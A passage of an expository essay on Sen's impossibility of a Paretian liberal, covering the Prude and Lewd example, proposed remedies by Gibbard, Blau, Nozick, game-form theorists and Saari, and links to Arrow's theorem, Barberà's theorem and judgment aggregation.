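Most liberals want much more than this. They would protect everyone, and would let each person choose the colour of their own walls whatever else was happening in the world, which covers a huge number of pairs. Since the weak condition leads to a contradiction, so do the stronger ones. Geist (2009), in lecture slides also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, sets out Sen's proof from an even weaker condition, under which each of the two people decides their pair only when they prefer a particular one of its alternatives. The only proviso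 is that this alternative differs between the two people, and so does the other alternative in the pair.

Suppose first that the two pairs share an alternative. Person 1 settles *x* against *y*, and person 2 settles *x* against *z*.

| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Person 2 | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| Everyone else | any ordering with *y* above *z* |

Society prefers *x* to *y* because person 1 does, *y* to *z* because everyone does, and *z* to *x* because person 2 does. This is a cycle, so there is no best alternative.

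The two pairs may instead have nothing in common, so that person 1 settles *x* against *y* and person 2 settles *z* against *w*.

| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Person 2 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |
| Everyone else | any ordering with *w* above *x* and *y* above *z* |

Now society prefers *x* to *y* because person 1 does, *y* to *z* because everyone does, *z* to *w* because person 2 does, and *w* to *x* because everyone does, so again every alternative loses to another.

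If both people could settle the same pair, they might disagree, and society would then have to prefer each alternative to the other.

Each case needs only one profile, so the proof does not use the independence condition, which relates social preferences at different profiles.

### Prude, Lewd and the novel

Sen illustrated the theorem with a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the novel at the centre of a British obscenity trial in 1960. The three options are that one man reads it, a second man reads it, or nobody does. Sen later named the men Prude and Lewd.

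| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude would most like no one to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to. If *x* is no one reading the book, *y* is Prude reading it and *z* is Lewd reading it, these are the two orderings from the proof for pairs that share an alternative.

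- Prude doesn't want to read the book, and a liberal society shouldn't make him. Society therefore prefers no one reading it to Prude reading it.
- Lewd does want to read it, so society prefers Lewd reading it to no one reading it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by weak Pareto society does too.

If society leaves each man to decide for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Both of them would prefer the opposite.

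Buchanan's objection that a society has no preferences of its own doesn't remove the paradox, because rights and weak Pareto can both apply directly to choices. If a person has the right to settle a pair of alternatives, society may not choose the one that person likes less when the other is available. When all three options are available, Prude's right rules out Prude reading, Lewd's right rules out no one reading, and the unanimous preference rules out Lewd reading, so, as Geist notes, nothing is left to choose. Geist also considers restricting the domain but finds this hard to justify when such a small example produces the paradox.

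### A liberalism that never conflicts

The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected in 1971 that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. They argued that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom when that person's choice affects other people's welfare. Prude and Lewd each care what the other reads, so on this account liberalism does not determine who should read the book.

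Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, pointed out that this principle protects a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. It therefore adds nothing to the Pareto principle, since if one person wants something and nobody else minds, having it is already a Pareto improvement. He asked what such a liberal would say about a person who wants to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion that most people disapprove of. He called the principle an "empty box" and happily conceded that his theorem did not apply to it.

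*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* studies a similarly narrow condition for choices with uncertain results. A person's preference between two prospects becomes society's if everyone else would be equally well off under both, whatever happens. The 2025 paper identifies exactly which social preferences satisfy both this condition and a Pareto condition. These preferences value outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities and meet a further requirement about how society treats doubts over probabilities. The condition again does not apply to Prude and Lewd, because neither is indifferent to what the other reads.

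### Rights that conflict with each other

Minimal liberalism may give a person power over only one pair of social states. A right to choose your own shirt seems to require power over every pair of states that differ only in what you wear. In 1974 Allan Gibbard showed that rights this broad can conflict, even without weak Pareto.

Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Person 1 likes to match and person 2 likes to differ. The following rankings, which list person 1's shirt first, fit Gibbard's argument. *Individual Rights Revisited*, a later paper by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), uses these rankings to make a different point.

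| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | white–white | blue–blue | white–blue | blue–white |
| Person 2 | white–blue | blue–white | white–white | blue–blue |

If society respects both people's choice of shirt, it must prefer:

- white–white to blue–white, because person 1 does
- blue–white to blue–blue, because person 2 does
- blue–blue to white–blue, because person 1 does
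- white–blue to white–white, because person 2 does

The result is a cycle through all four states, so whatever the two are wearing, one of them wants to change.

Gibbard's first remedy was to count a preference only if it is unconditional. Someone who prefers white to blue whatever the other person wears has a claim to wear white. Person 1 wants to match person 2, so his preference is conditional, and so is person 2's. This remedy removes the cycle, but we don't usually think that people lose the right to choose their clothes because they first look at what others are wearing. Gibbard also proved that even these reduced rights conflict with weak Pareto.

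### Waiving a right

Gibbard's final proposal allowed people to give up their rights when using them would backfire. In his words, a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". With the novel, it works like this:

1. Prude could insist on his right not to read the book.
2. That leaves Lewd free to use his own right, and Lewd would read it.
3. Prude likes this result less than reading the book himself, so the rule treats him as having waived his right.
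4. Lewd's right still stands. He could lose nothing by claiming it, because it protects him from the state he likes least.

Society now prefers Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to no one reading it, so Prude reads it. Gibbard proved that if people waive their rights in such cases, some rule always respects both the remaining rights and weak Pareto.

This is a real possibility theorem, but it preserves the Pareto principle by weakening the rights. It also treats Prude's ranking as a waiver, without requiring his consent. Prude might prefer reading the book to letting Lewd read it and still refuse to give up his right, perhaps because he thinks no decent person should agree to such a thing. In that case, the rule would take away his right against his will.

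### Preferences about other people's business

Each man in the example cares more about the other's reading than about his own. Julian Blau, who had corrected Arrow's theorem, used this fact in 1975 to explain the paradox. A ranking gives a clue to strength of feeling when one pair of alternatives lies inside another. Prude ranks no one reading first, himself reading second and Lewd reading third. He must therefore prefer no one reading to Lewd reading, which is Lewd's business, more strongly than he prefers no one reading to himself reading, which is his own. Blau called a person meddlesome if he opposes another person's preference about that person's own pair and feels more strongly about that pair than about his own.

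With two people, Sen's cycle arises only if both are meddlesome. In the proof for separate pairs, for example, person 1 ranks their own pair, *x* and *y*, between person 2's pair, *w* and *z*, while person 2 ranks *w* and *z* between *x* and *y*. Blau proposed that rights should lapse in such cases.

With three people, the cycle no longer requires any meddling in this sense:

| | Settles | Ordering |
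|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a* against *b* | *f*, *a*, *d*, *e*, *b*, *c* |
| Person 2 | *c* against *d* | *b*, *c*, *f*, *a*, *d*, *e* |
| Person 3 | *e* against *f* | *d*, *e*, *b*, *c*, *f*, *a* |

The three rights make society prefer *a* to *b*, *c* to *d* and *e* to *f*, and everyone prefers *b* to *c*, *d* to *e* and *f* to *a*. These preferences form a cycle of six alternatives. But nobody is to blame under Blau's test, because no one ranks their own pair inside another person's pair. Person 1, for example, ranks *a* and *b* second and fifth, person 2's pair third and sixth, and person 3's pair first and fourth.

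In 1976 Sen kept the rights and weakened the Pareto principle. He distinguished a person's preferences from those the person wants society to count. Lewd might enjoy seeing Prude read Lawrence but accept that what Prude reads is up to Prude, and ask society to ignore his wish. The Pareto principle then no longer requires society to rank Prude reading above Lewd reading. Following the two rights gives a ranking without a cycle, with Lewd reading first, no one reading second and Prude reading last. Sen proved that one person who respects everybody's rights in this way is enough to avoid the paradox, provided that the rights don't conflict with each other as they do in the shirt example. This fits his 1970 remark that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices rather than on a rule for social choice.

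Ignoring such preferences is harder to justify when the person who holds them hasn't asked for them to be ignored. Geist observes that Prude may not be nosy, but may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell the story with the same two rankings but kinder motives. One man thinks the book excellent, would most like the other to read it, and would hate for it to go unread. The other thinks it terrible and would rather read it himself than have someone else read it. An aggregation rule uses only the rankings, so it can't discount the preferences in Sen's story without also discounting them in this one.

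### Rights as limits on what society decides

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to use rights to help rank social states. In his view, rights first fix some features of the world, and society then uses its ranking to choose among the states that remain. If Prude may decide what Prude reads and Lewd may decide what Lewd reads, society does not choose what either of them reads.

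Buchanan made a similar objection in an exchange with Sen in *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996. He argued that nobody has a right to choose between complete states of society. A person controls one component of the state, such as what he reads, and other people control the rest. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, Erasmo treats this exchange and the one with Hillinger and Lapham as parts of the two main debates about Sen's liberalism.

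Nozick's view is coherent, and many people will find it more natural than Sen's account of rights, but it doesn't reconcile rights with the Pareto principle. Once both men have chosen, Lewd is reading the book, and both would still prefer that Prude were reading it. Nozick gives a reason for society not to act on this shared preference, which amounts to saying that rights should override weak Pareto. Sen also objected to any theory that fixes people's rights without regard to the consequences. He pointed out that a terrible famine can occur without anyone's property rights being violated.

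### Rights as permitted moves

Several authors developed Nozick's idea with game theory, including Peter Gärdenfors in 1981, Robert Sugden in 1985, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura in 1992. They described rights by a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not people's preferences. Your right to choose between two shirts means that the rules permit you to wear either one and forbid others to stop you. On this account, society respects the right if everyone keeps to the permitted actions, whatever the outcome.

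Gaertner and colleagues used their two shirt-wearers to argue that Sen's formulation misrepresents this right. Suppose that neither person knows the other's tastes, and each plays safe by avoiding the worst possible result. Person 1 wears white, because wearing blue might lead to blue–white. Person 2 also wears white, because wearing blue might lead to blue–blue. The outcome is white–white. But person 2 prefers white–blue, which differs only in the colour of his own shirt. If his right is to decide between those two outcomes, society has violated it, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

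A defender of Sen could reply that the right might cover the other pair, in which person 1 wears blue. Pattanaik and Xu answer that suitable preferences would cause the same problem there. They trace the problem to Sen's condition implicitly requiring that if society must reject an alternative when only two are available, it must also reject it when there are more. If person 1 owned only a white shirt, and person 2 knew it, person 2's free choice would always produce what Sen's condition requires, but the conflict appears when person 1 also has a choice.

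They also doubt that any aggregation rule could describe the situation. If both people become optimists and aim for their best possible outcome, person 1 still wears white but person 2 now wears blue. The outcome changes even though neither person's ranking does, which no aggregation rule allows.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen's example doesn't fit a game form as it stands. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two men's choices are not independent, since at most one of them can read the book. Pattanaik and Xu call this a classical allocation problem, in which a planner must assign one indivisible object. So give each man his own copy. There are now four states, and the following rankings keep the order of the original three:

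- **Prude:** no one reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read.
- **Lewd:** both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, no one reads.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude's worst, Lewd's best | Second best for both |
| Prude doesn't read | Third best for both | Prude's best, Lewd's worst |

Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does. When each man follows his own interest, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude read. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for everyone than another possible result. Both preferences are unconditional in Gibbard's sense, so his first remedy would not help.

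The game form thus explains what it is to have a right better than Sen's condition does, but it doesn't remove the paradox. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, say that many supporters of this approach, including Sugden himself and Gaertner and colleagues, have recognised that the conflict with the Pareto principle is unavoidable.

Sen replied to the game-form approach in several papers, notably in 1983 and 1992. He accepted that it captures something important about freedom, but he denied that outcomes could be left out. An unconscious patient makes no moves in any game, yet a doctor who gives a treatment that the patient is known to reject fails to respect the patient's liberty. Similarly, people who object to passive smoking want smoke-free air, and society chooses rules about where others may smoke according to whether those rules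 provide it. Gaertner and colleagues had asked how a society decides which actions to permit. Sen thought the answer would usually depend on the outcomes that his own condition describes.

Pattanaik and Xu are sympathetic to game forms but point out that they also leave out motives. In most modern societies, an employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. The worker's freedom of religion forbids dismissal with that motive, whereas a game form must either permit the dismissal or forbid it altogether. The same problem arises with the right to criticise the government, which would be worth little if officials could punish critics under some other pretext.

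### Trading rights away

People in a prisoner's dilemma can escape it if they can make a binding agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would gain. Gärdenfors offered a general version of this as a solution to Sen's paradox. If everyone acting together can bring about any outcome, and people form groups whenever all the members would benefit, rational people will use and waive their rights in a way that leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome.

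The contract would be hard to enforce, because after signing it Lewd would still like to read the book and Prude would still like to put it down. Sen asked who would check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages, or that Lewd had no hidden copy. Enforcing such contracts would mean inspecting what people do in private, which their rights were supposed to prevent. Sen also doubted that the two men would necessarily want the contract. Lewd may prefer the outcome in which Prude reads the book and still think it better to read what he likes himself and leave Prude in peace. Anyone who says he must sign is assuming that he acts on every preference he has, including those about other people's lives.

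Some rights can't be signed away. McQuillin and Sugden give an example based on a passage in Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*. A mine owner is the only employer in town and wants her workers to go to church.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Worker | job without church, job with church, no job and no church, church without a job |
| Owner | job with church, church without a job, no job and no church, job without church |

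Suppose the worker keeps his freedom of worship whatever he signs, and an employment contract ends only if both agree. Once hired, he would stop going to church. The owner foresees this and doesn't hire him, so he has no job and stays away from church. Both would prefer that he had the job and went to church. They would reach that outcome if he could give up his freedom of worship in the contract. They might also reach it if she could dismiss him whenever she liked, because she could threaten him with dismissal.

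So the Pareto principle favours letting the worker sell this right. It isn't clear that a liberal should agree, because an employer with no competitors would then decide where people pray. Even Hayek thought that the manager of a mining town could become a petty tyrant. McQuillin and Sugden conclude that their analysis confirms Sen's insight, because a procedure that respects rights can lead rational people to results they all regret.

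### Experts, republicans and people who see things differently

The conflict can also arise when a group combines judgments about facts. For example, a hospital committee might let its heart specialists decide whether a patient has a certain condition and its drug specialists decide whether a drug is unsafe for anyone who has it.

| | The patient has the condition | The drug is unsafe for anyone with the condition | The drug is unsafe for this patient |
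|---|---|---|---|
| Heart specialists | Yes | No | No |
| Drug specialists | No | Yes | No |
| Committee, following the experts | Yes | Yes | Must be yes |

Every member thinks the drug is safe for this patient, but if the committee accepts each group's verdict on its own subject, it must conclude that the drug is unsafe. A right to decide one question conflicts here with respect for unanimity, as it did in the example of the novel.

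In 2004 Christian List found a version of the paradox in the republican theory of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes. List argued that this idea, written as a formal condition, closely resembles minimal liberalism and conflicts with weak Pareto in the same way. Other liberals can reply that the paradox doesn't arise in a society where people happen not to be meddlesome. Republicans can't rely on this reply, because people who are left alone only because others have agreeable preferences are in the same position as the slave with a kind master.

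All these arguments assume that people agree on what counts as a private matter. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption and lets people see the same social state in different ways. Lewd may think two states differ only in what he reads at home, while someone who considers the book blasphemous may think they also differ in whether the town tolerates an offence against God. They can agree that everyone should control their own private sphere and still disagree about who has the right to choose between these states. Chung's results imply that as such differences in perspective multiply, it can quickly become impossible to find a social choice consistent with the rights society has assigned.

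## Common explanations of Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Prude and Lewd in Sen's example have the same orderings as voters 1 and 2 in Arrow's example of the voting cycle. This is surprising, because Sen's theorem needs neither independence nor a transitive social preference, the two assumptions that critics of Arrow's theorem most often attack. Several authors have therefore looked for a common cause of the two theorems. Their explanations are similar but lead to different remedies.

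### Voters with circular preferences

In 1998 Saari argued that both theorems have conditions that stop a rule from using the fact that each person's preferences are transitive.

In Arrow's example, each voter's preferences are transitive, but majorities of two to one prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The totals would be the same if two voters each had those cyclic preferences and the third had the opposite preference on every pair. A cycle would be a fair result for this second group, because two of the three voters hold exactly those preferences. Pairwise majority voting uses only the totals, so it must produce the same cycle for both groups.

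If we ignore who holds which preferences, three voters can produce these totals in five ways. In the table, "cyclic" means preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

| One voter | Another voter | The remaining voter |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| cyclic | the reverse | cyclic |
| *x*, *y*, *z* | *z*, *y*, *x* | cyclic |
| *y*, *z*, *x* | *x*, *z*, *y* | cyclic |
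| *z*, *x*, *y* | *y*, *x*, *z* | cyclic |

In every row but the first, the first two voters disagree about all three pairs. If they cancel each other out, only a cyclic voter remains. According to Risse's *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Saari later argued that a cycle is therefore the natural outcome in 80% of these cases, while Arrow's voters should produce a tie.

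This illustration assumes that the rule treats all voters alike, since otherwise the totals would not determine the result. Saari's general argument covers rules that give people unequal power. Weak Pareto ensures that for each pair, somebody can sometimes reverse the social ranking by changing their own. If this is always the same person, that person is a dictator. Otherwise, there are two people with such power over different pairs. Suppose person 1 can reverse society's ranking of *x* and *y*, and person 2 can reverse its ranking of *y* and *z*, as long as their other preferences and everyone else's stay fixed. Both can make these changes and still have an ordering:

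| | Fixed preference | Can switch between |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *y* over *z* | *x*, *y*, *z* and *y*, *x*, *z* |
| Person 1 | *z* over *y* | *z*, *x*, *y* and *z*, *y*, *x* |
| Person 2 | *x* over *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* and *x*, *z*, *y* |
| Person 2 | *y* over *x* | *y*, *z*, *x* and *z*, *y*, *x* |

Nobody changes how they rank *x* against *z*, so by independence society's ranking of the two stays the same. If society prefers *z* to *x*, persons 1 and 2 can make it prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, which completes a cycle. If it prefers *x* to *z*, they can produce the opposite cycle. The argument works however people rank *x* against *z*, even if some people's own preferences are cyclic as a result. So requiring everyone to have an ordering doesn't prevent the social cycle.

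### The comparisons that Sen's proof never uses

Saari's explanation is simpler for Sen's theorem. Let *x* mean that no one reads the novel, *y* that Prude reads it, and *z* that Lewd reads it. Prude's preference decides the social ranking of *x* and *y*, and Lewd's decides the ranking of *x* and *z*. The table shows only the preferences that Sen's conditions use.

| | *x* and *y* | *y* and *z* | *x* and *z* |
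|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | – |
| Lewd | – | *y* over *z* | *z* over *x* |
| Everyone else | – | *y* over *z* | – |
| Society | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *z* over *x* |

We can fill the gaps with orderings, for example by letting Prude prefer *x* to *z* and Lewd prefer *y* to *x*, as they do in the story. We can also copy society's preference into every gap. Then everybody prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, and weak Pareto alone requires a cycle. The rights and unanimous preferences in the table are the same in both cases, so Sen's conditions require the same cycle.

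Saari's claim that every profile of orderings can be matched with one in which all voters have cyclic preferences is too strong. If Prude ranks the alternatives *x*, *z*, *y*, the preferences used are *x* over *y* and *z* over *y*, which cannot form part of a cycle however *x* and *z* are ranked. But the explanation needs the claim to hold only for profiles that lead to a social cycle, so this mistake does not affect it.

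The parallel with Arrow's theorem is not exact, as Saari acknowledges in a footnote. Three voters with the same cyclic preferences would produce three-to-none majorities at every step of the cycle, which voters with orderings never can. The majority cycle therefore matches only a two-to-one vote for cyclic preferences, whereas Sen's cycle matches a unanimous one.

### Is the assumption really lost?

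Saari argues that both theorems abandon the transitivity of individual preferences even though they take it as a premise, because a restriction helps only if it excludes the cases that cause trouble. For example, the expression 1/(*s* − 4) has no value when *s* is 4. If *s* and *t* are the coordinates of a point on a plane, considering only the points where *t* is 10 doesn't remove the problem, because *s* is 4 at one of them. Similarly, people with transitive preferences can still produce the comparisons that lead to a cycle.

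This answers the charge that Saari overlooked a premise, but he draws the stronger conclusion that Arrow's theorem shows only that a group wanting rational results shouldn't use procedures meant for irrational voters. A procedure that also works for irrational voters isn't necessarily meant for them. Whether to give up such procedures depends on the case for independence, which Saari's explanation does not refute. Majority voting also uses only the same pairwise totals, yet it produces an ordering whenever preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

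Saari supports his diagnosis by showing how little extra information is needed to avoid dictatorship. Suppose there are three alternatives, *x*, *y* and *z*, and nobody is indifferent between any of them. Society copies person 1's ordering, except that if *x* and *y* are next to each other in it, a majority of the other voters decides which of the two goes first. Swapping neighbours in an ordering produces another ordering, so this rule never leads to a cycle. It satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. It violates independence only in that society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends on whether person 1 puts *z* between them. Saari does not recommend this rule, since person 1 still has far too much power. Allowing a rule to use the same information about every voter and every pair leads to his weaker version of independence and to the Borda count.

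### Risse's defence of pairwise comparison

Risse accepts Saari's objection to plain majority voting but thinks it doesn't apply to a better method, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In Arrow's example there are nine pairwise votes, one from each voter on each pair. The rankings *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y* each agree with five of them, and the other three rankings each agree with four, so the method produces a three-way tie instead of a cycle.

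If some voters really have cyclic preferences, this method may impose an ordering when a cycle would represent them better. Risse replies that supporters of the Borda count can't use this against him, because their method requires rankings and doesn't apply to such voters. If everybody has a ranking, he argues, the problem never arises. He claims only that both methods are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should convert the other, not that his method is better.

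Saari (2006) answered in *Which is better* that the Borda count applies to cyclic voters. An alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its pairwise contests. A cyclic voter supports each of *x*, *y* and *z* in one contest, so their ballot adds one point to every score and doesn't change the ranking.

Saari is right about this, but his answer weakens his explanation. If Borda scores depend only on pairwise totals, all five groups of voters in the table above must get the same Borda result, a tie at three points each. The Borda count therefore does not distinguish Arrow's voters from cyclic ones any better than majority voting does. It avoids the cycle because it adds up all the pairwise results before ranking anything, while majority voting settles each pair separately.

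### Restricting weak Pareto, or the rights

Saari responds to Sen's theorem by suggesting a change to weak Pareto. He questions why society should compare *x* or *y* with anything else if a person has the right to decide between them. His modified condition applies only to pairs in which neither alternative falls under anyone's right. When people's rights cover separate sets of alternatives, some rule satisfies this condition, respects the rights and never produces a cycle. For example, each person can rank the alternatives in their own set, the Borda count can rank those that fall under nobody's right, and a fixed order of the sets can complete the social ranking.

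The fixed order is a serious drawback of this solution. If person 1 decides how *x* and *y* are ranked and person 2 decides how *z* and *w* are ranked, the rule may always place *x* and *y* above *z* and *w*, even if everyone prefers both *z* and *w* to either *x* or *y*. Saari offers the condition as an example of where his analysis leads, not as the best answer.

In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron restrict the rights instead. They interpret Sen's cycle as a sign that people are using their rights to harm each other. In their terms, a choice of *x* over *y* imposes a "strong negative externality" on anyone who ranks *y* above *x* with at least one other alternative in between. Each man ranks a third option between the two that the other chooses between, so Lewd's decision to read imposes this externality on Prude, and Prude's refusal to read imposes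 it on Lewd. If a right lapses whenever its use would have this effect, Sen's cycle disappears.

The authors compare this to laws against noise, which allow people to play music until it disturbs the neighbours enough for someone to complain. They also suggest that cycles may appear when people who have put up with a harm gain the power to resist it. When diners who didn't smoke had no say over smoking in restaurants, smokers did as they liked. Once non-smokers gained some power, there were claims, counterclaims and debates over legislation.

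Saari and Petron state that everybody suffers a strong negative externality in every cycle of this kind, and that their restriction prevents all such cycles. Neither claim holds in general. A bystander who ranks the alternatives *y*, *x*, *z* dislikes both Prude's choice and Lewd's, but in each case the two alternatives are next to each other in the bystander's ordering. Nor does the restriction prevent the following cycle:

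| | Settles | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *x* against *y* | *x*, *z*, *y* |
| Person 2 | *y* against *z* | *y*, *x*, *z* |
| Person 3 | *z* against *x* | *z*, *y*, *x* |

Society prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Each of these preferences has opponents, but no opponent ranks another alternative between the two being compared. The restriction does rule out any cycle that includes a unanimous preference, as Sen's does.

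A liberal may object more strongly to the effect of Saari and Petron's restriction on Prude and Lewd. Both rights lapse, so Lewd loses his right to read the book because Prude strongly dislikes the idea of him reading it. Saari and Petron think the private sphere that John Stuart Mill defended excludes actions with victims. But if strong dislike is enough to make someone a victim, Sen's objection to Hillinger and Lapham's version of liberalism can also be made to their restriction.

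### Missing information and welfarism

According to Sen, Arrow's framework lacks information that people's rankings do not contain. Arrow ruled out comparisons of utility, but he did not assume that society must decide by something like a vote. That requirement follows from his conditions taken together, as Sen emphasised in his 1998 Nobel lecture. The conditions also imply neutrality, which Sen considers a flattering name for a restriction on information. Under neutrality, a rule may count who prefers *x* to *y* but may not consider whether *x* divides income equally or leaves half the population destitute.

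Relying on rankings alone may suit an election better than an economist's assessment of social welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this restriction is easier to justify if the rule is a voting method. Sen adds that an assessment of welfare should also consider the interests of people who don't vote.

If utilities can be compared between people, a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, but the liberal paradox remains. Even if Lewd's reading the book would upset Prude far more than it would please Lewd, few liberals would conclude that Lewd should put it down, because the choice is his regardless of how much he wants to read it. Weak Pareto would also still rank Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, since both men prefer that, however strongly each feels.

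Sen used the paradox to criticise welfarism, the view that only people's utilities or preferences matter in judging social states. A tax might move money from a rich man to a poor one, and in a second case the poor man might enjoy tormenting the rich one. If the gains and losses of utility are the same in both cases, a welfarist must judge the tax and the torment alike. Sen made this kind of objection to utilitarianism and other welfarist theories in 1979.

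Weak Pareto applies only when everyone agrees, so it seems much safer than those theories. But when everyone does agree, it requires society to follow their preferences whatever those preferences are about. No other fact can count against them, including the fact that the choice concerns what Lewd reads in private. Weak Pareto is therefore a limited form of welfarism, and Sen's theorem shows that even a limited form can override a right. Saari and Petron say Sen's writings present the result as "a fundamental divide between welfarism and liberalism".

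A welfarist can reply that a right has little point if using it leaves both men with an outcome they like less. Sen agrees that unanimous preferences matter, but he thinks that liberty matters too and that each limits the other. To decide which should prevail, society needs to know people's desires and also their political values, including what priority they would give to personal liberty. It also needs to consider two aspects of liberty: whether people are in charge of their own choices, and whether they can achieve what they would choose in private life.

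This proposal is more demanding than adding utilities to the ballots. People may also disagree about the priority of liberty, and Sen acknowledges that settling the question may itself require a social choice. Arrow's problem could then arise again in making that choice.

### Barberà's theorem on separate decisions

In 1832 the statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed to describe the "mean man" of a population by averaging each of its measurements separately. The mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that such a man might be impossible. Right-angled triangles show the difficulty. Averaging the corresponding sides of a 3-4-5 triangle and a 5-12-13 triangle gives 4, 8 and 9. But 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81, so the average triangle isn't right-angled.

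Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, credits this history to the mathematician Bernard Monjardet and proves a theorem about rules that work in a similar way. They make a separate decision about each pair of alternatives, and each decision excludes some of the possible results. When the result is a strict ranking of three alternatives, the decisions work as follows:

| Decision | Rankings that remain possible |
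|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | *x*, *y*, *z*; *x*, *z*, *y*; *z*, *x*, *y* |
| *y* over *z* | *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *x*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x* |
| *z* over *x* | *y*, *z*, *x*; *z*, *x*, *y*; *z*, *y*, *x* |

Any two of these decisions leave exactly one ranking, but all three together leave none. The theorem concerns rules with three properties:

- **Local:** each decision depends only on how people rank the pair in question, and the decisions together determine the result.
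- **Restricted:** some combinations of decisions leave no possible result.
- **Flexible:** at some profile, decisions about two pairs that share an alternative can each change the result, whatever the rule decides about the third pair.

Barberà proved that under any such rule, one person has all the power, in the sense that nobody else's preferences affect the result.

The proof first supposes that, at a single profile, one person could change the decision about *x* and *y*, and a different person could change the decision about *y* and *z*. Together they could produce four combinations of decisions, at least one of which leaves no possible result, so two people can't have such power at the same profile. The rest of the proof shows that the person who has it at one profile has it at all of them. Saari's general argument also depends on two people who can each change the ranking of a different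 pair, but he explains the resulting cycle in terms of transitivity.

Arrow's theorem follows because independence makes a rule local, the transitivity of the social ranking makes it restricted, and weak Pareto makes it flexible. Weak Pareto also ensures that the person with all the power is a dictator, not someone whose preferences society always reverses. The theorem also covers Wilson's result and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting. An election produces a winner instead of a ranking, and the decision about each pair eliminates one of the two candidates.

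Sen's theorem needs only the first step, because Sen's conditions require what that step shows to be impossible. Minimal liberalism gives two people power over different pairs, and weak Pareto settles the remaining comparisons at the profile where their choices conflict. The second step may not apply to Sen's rule, which need not satisfy independence elsewhere.

Barberà proved the theorem for decisions with only two possible results, so it covers the versions of Arrow's and Sen's theorems in which the social preference has no ties. He expected the same ideas to work when ties are possible but left that extension for later. He also limited his comments on Sen's theorem to its formal structure, since people disagree about whether Sen's condition describes rights well.

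### Inconsistent majority judgments

The difficulty does not depend on preferences. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied courts whose judges must decide several connected questions. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
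| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. If the court votes on the first two questions and infers the answer to the third, it finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes only on liability, it finds the defendant not liable but has no agreed reasons for that verdict.

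Arrow's example has the same form if we treat each preference as a judgment about which of two alternatives is better.

| | *x* is better than *y* | *y* is better than *z* | *z* is better than *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here, transitivity makes the majority's answers inconsistent, as the legal rule does in the court case.

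Judgment aggregation is the study of combining individual judgments on logically connected propositions into collective judgments. In 2007 Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for sets of propositions with enough logical connections between them. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent individual judgments on all the propositions and always returns consistent collective judgments on all of them. If it respects unanimity and decides each proposition using only people's judgments on that proposition, it must always adopt one particular person's judgments. When there are at least three alternatives, statements that one is better than another have enough connections, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows.

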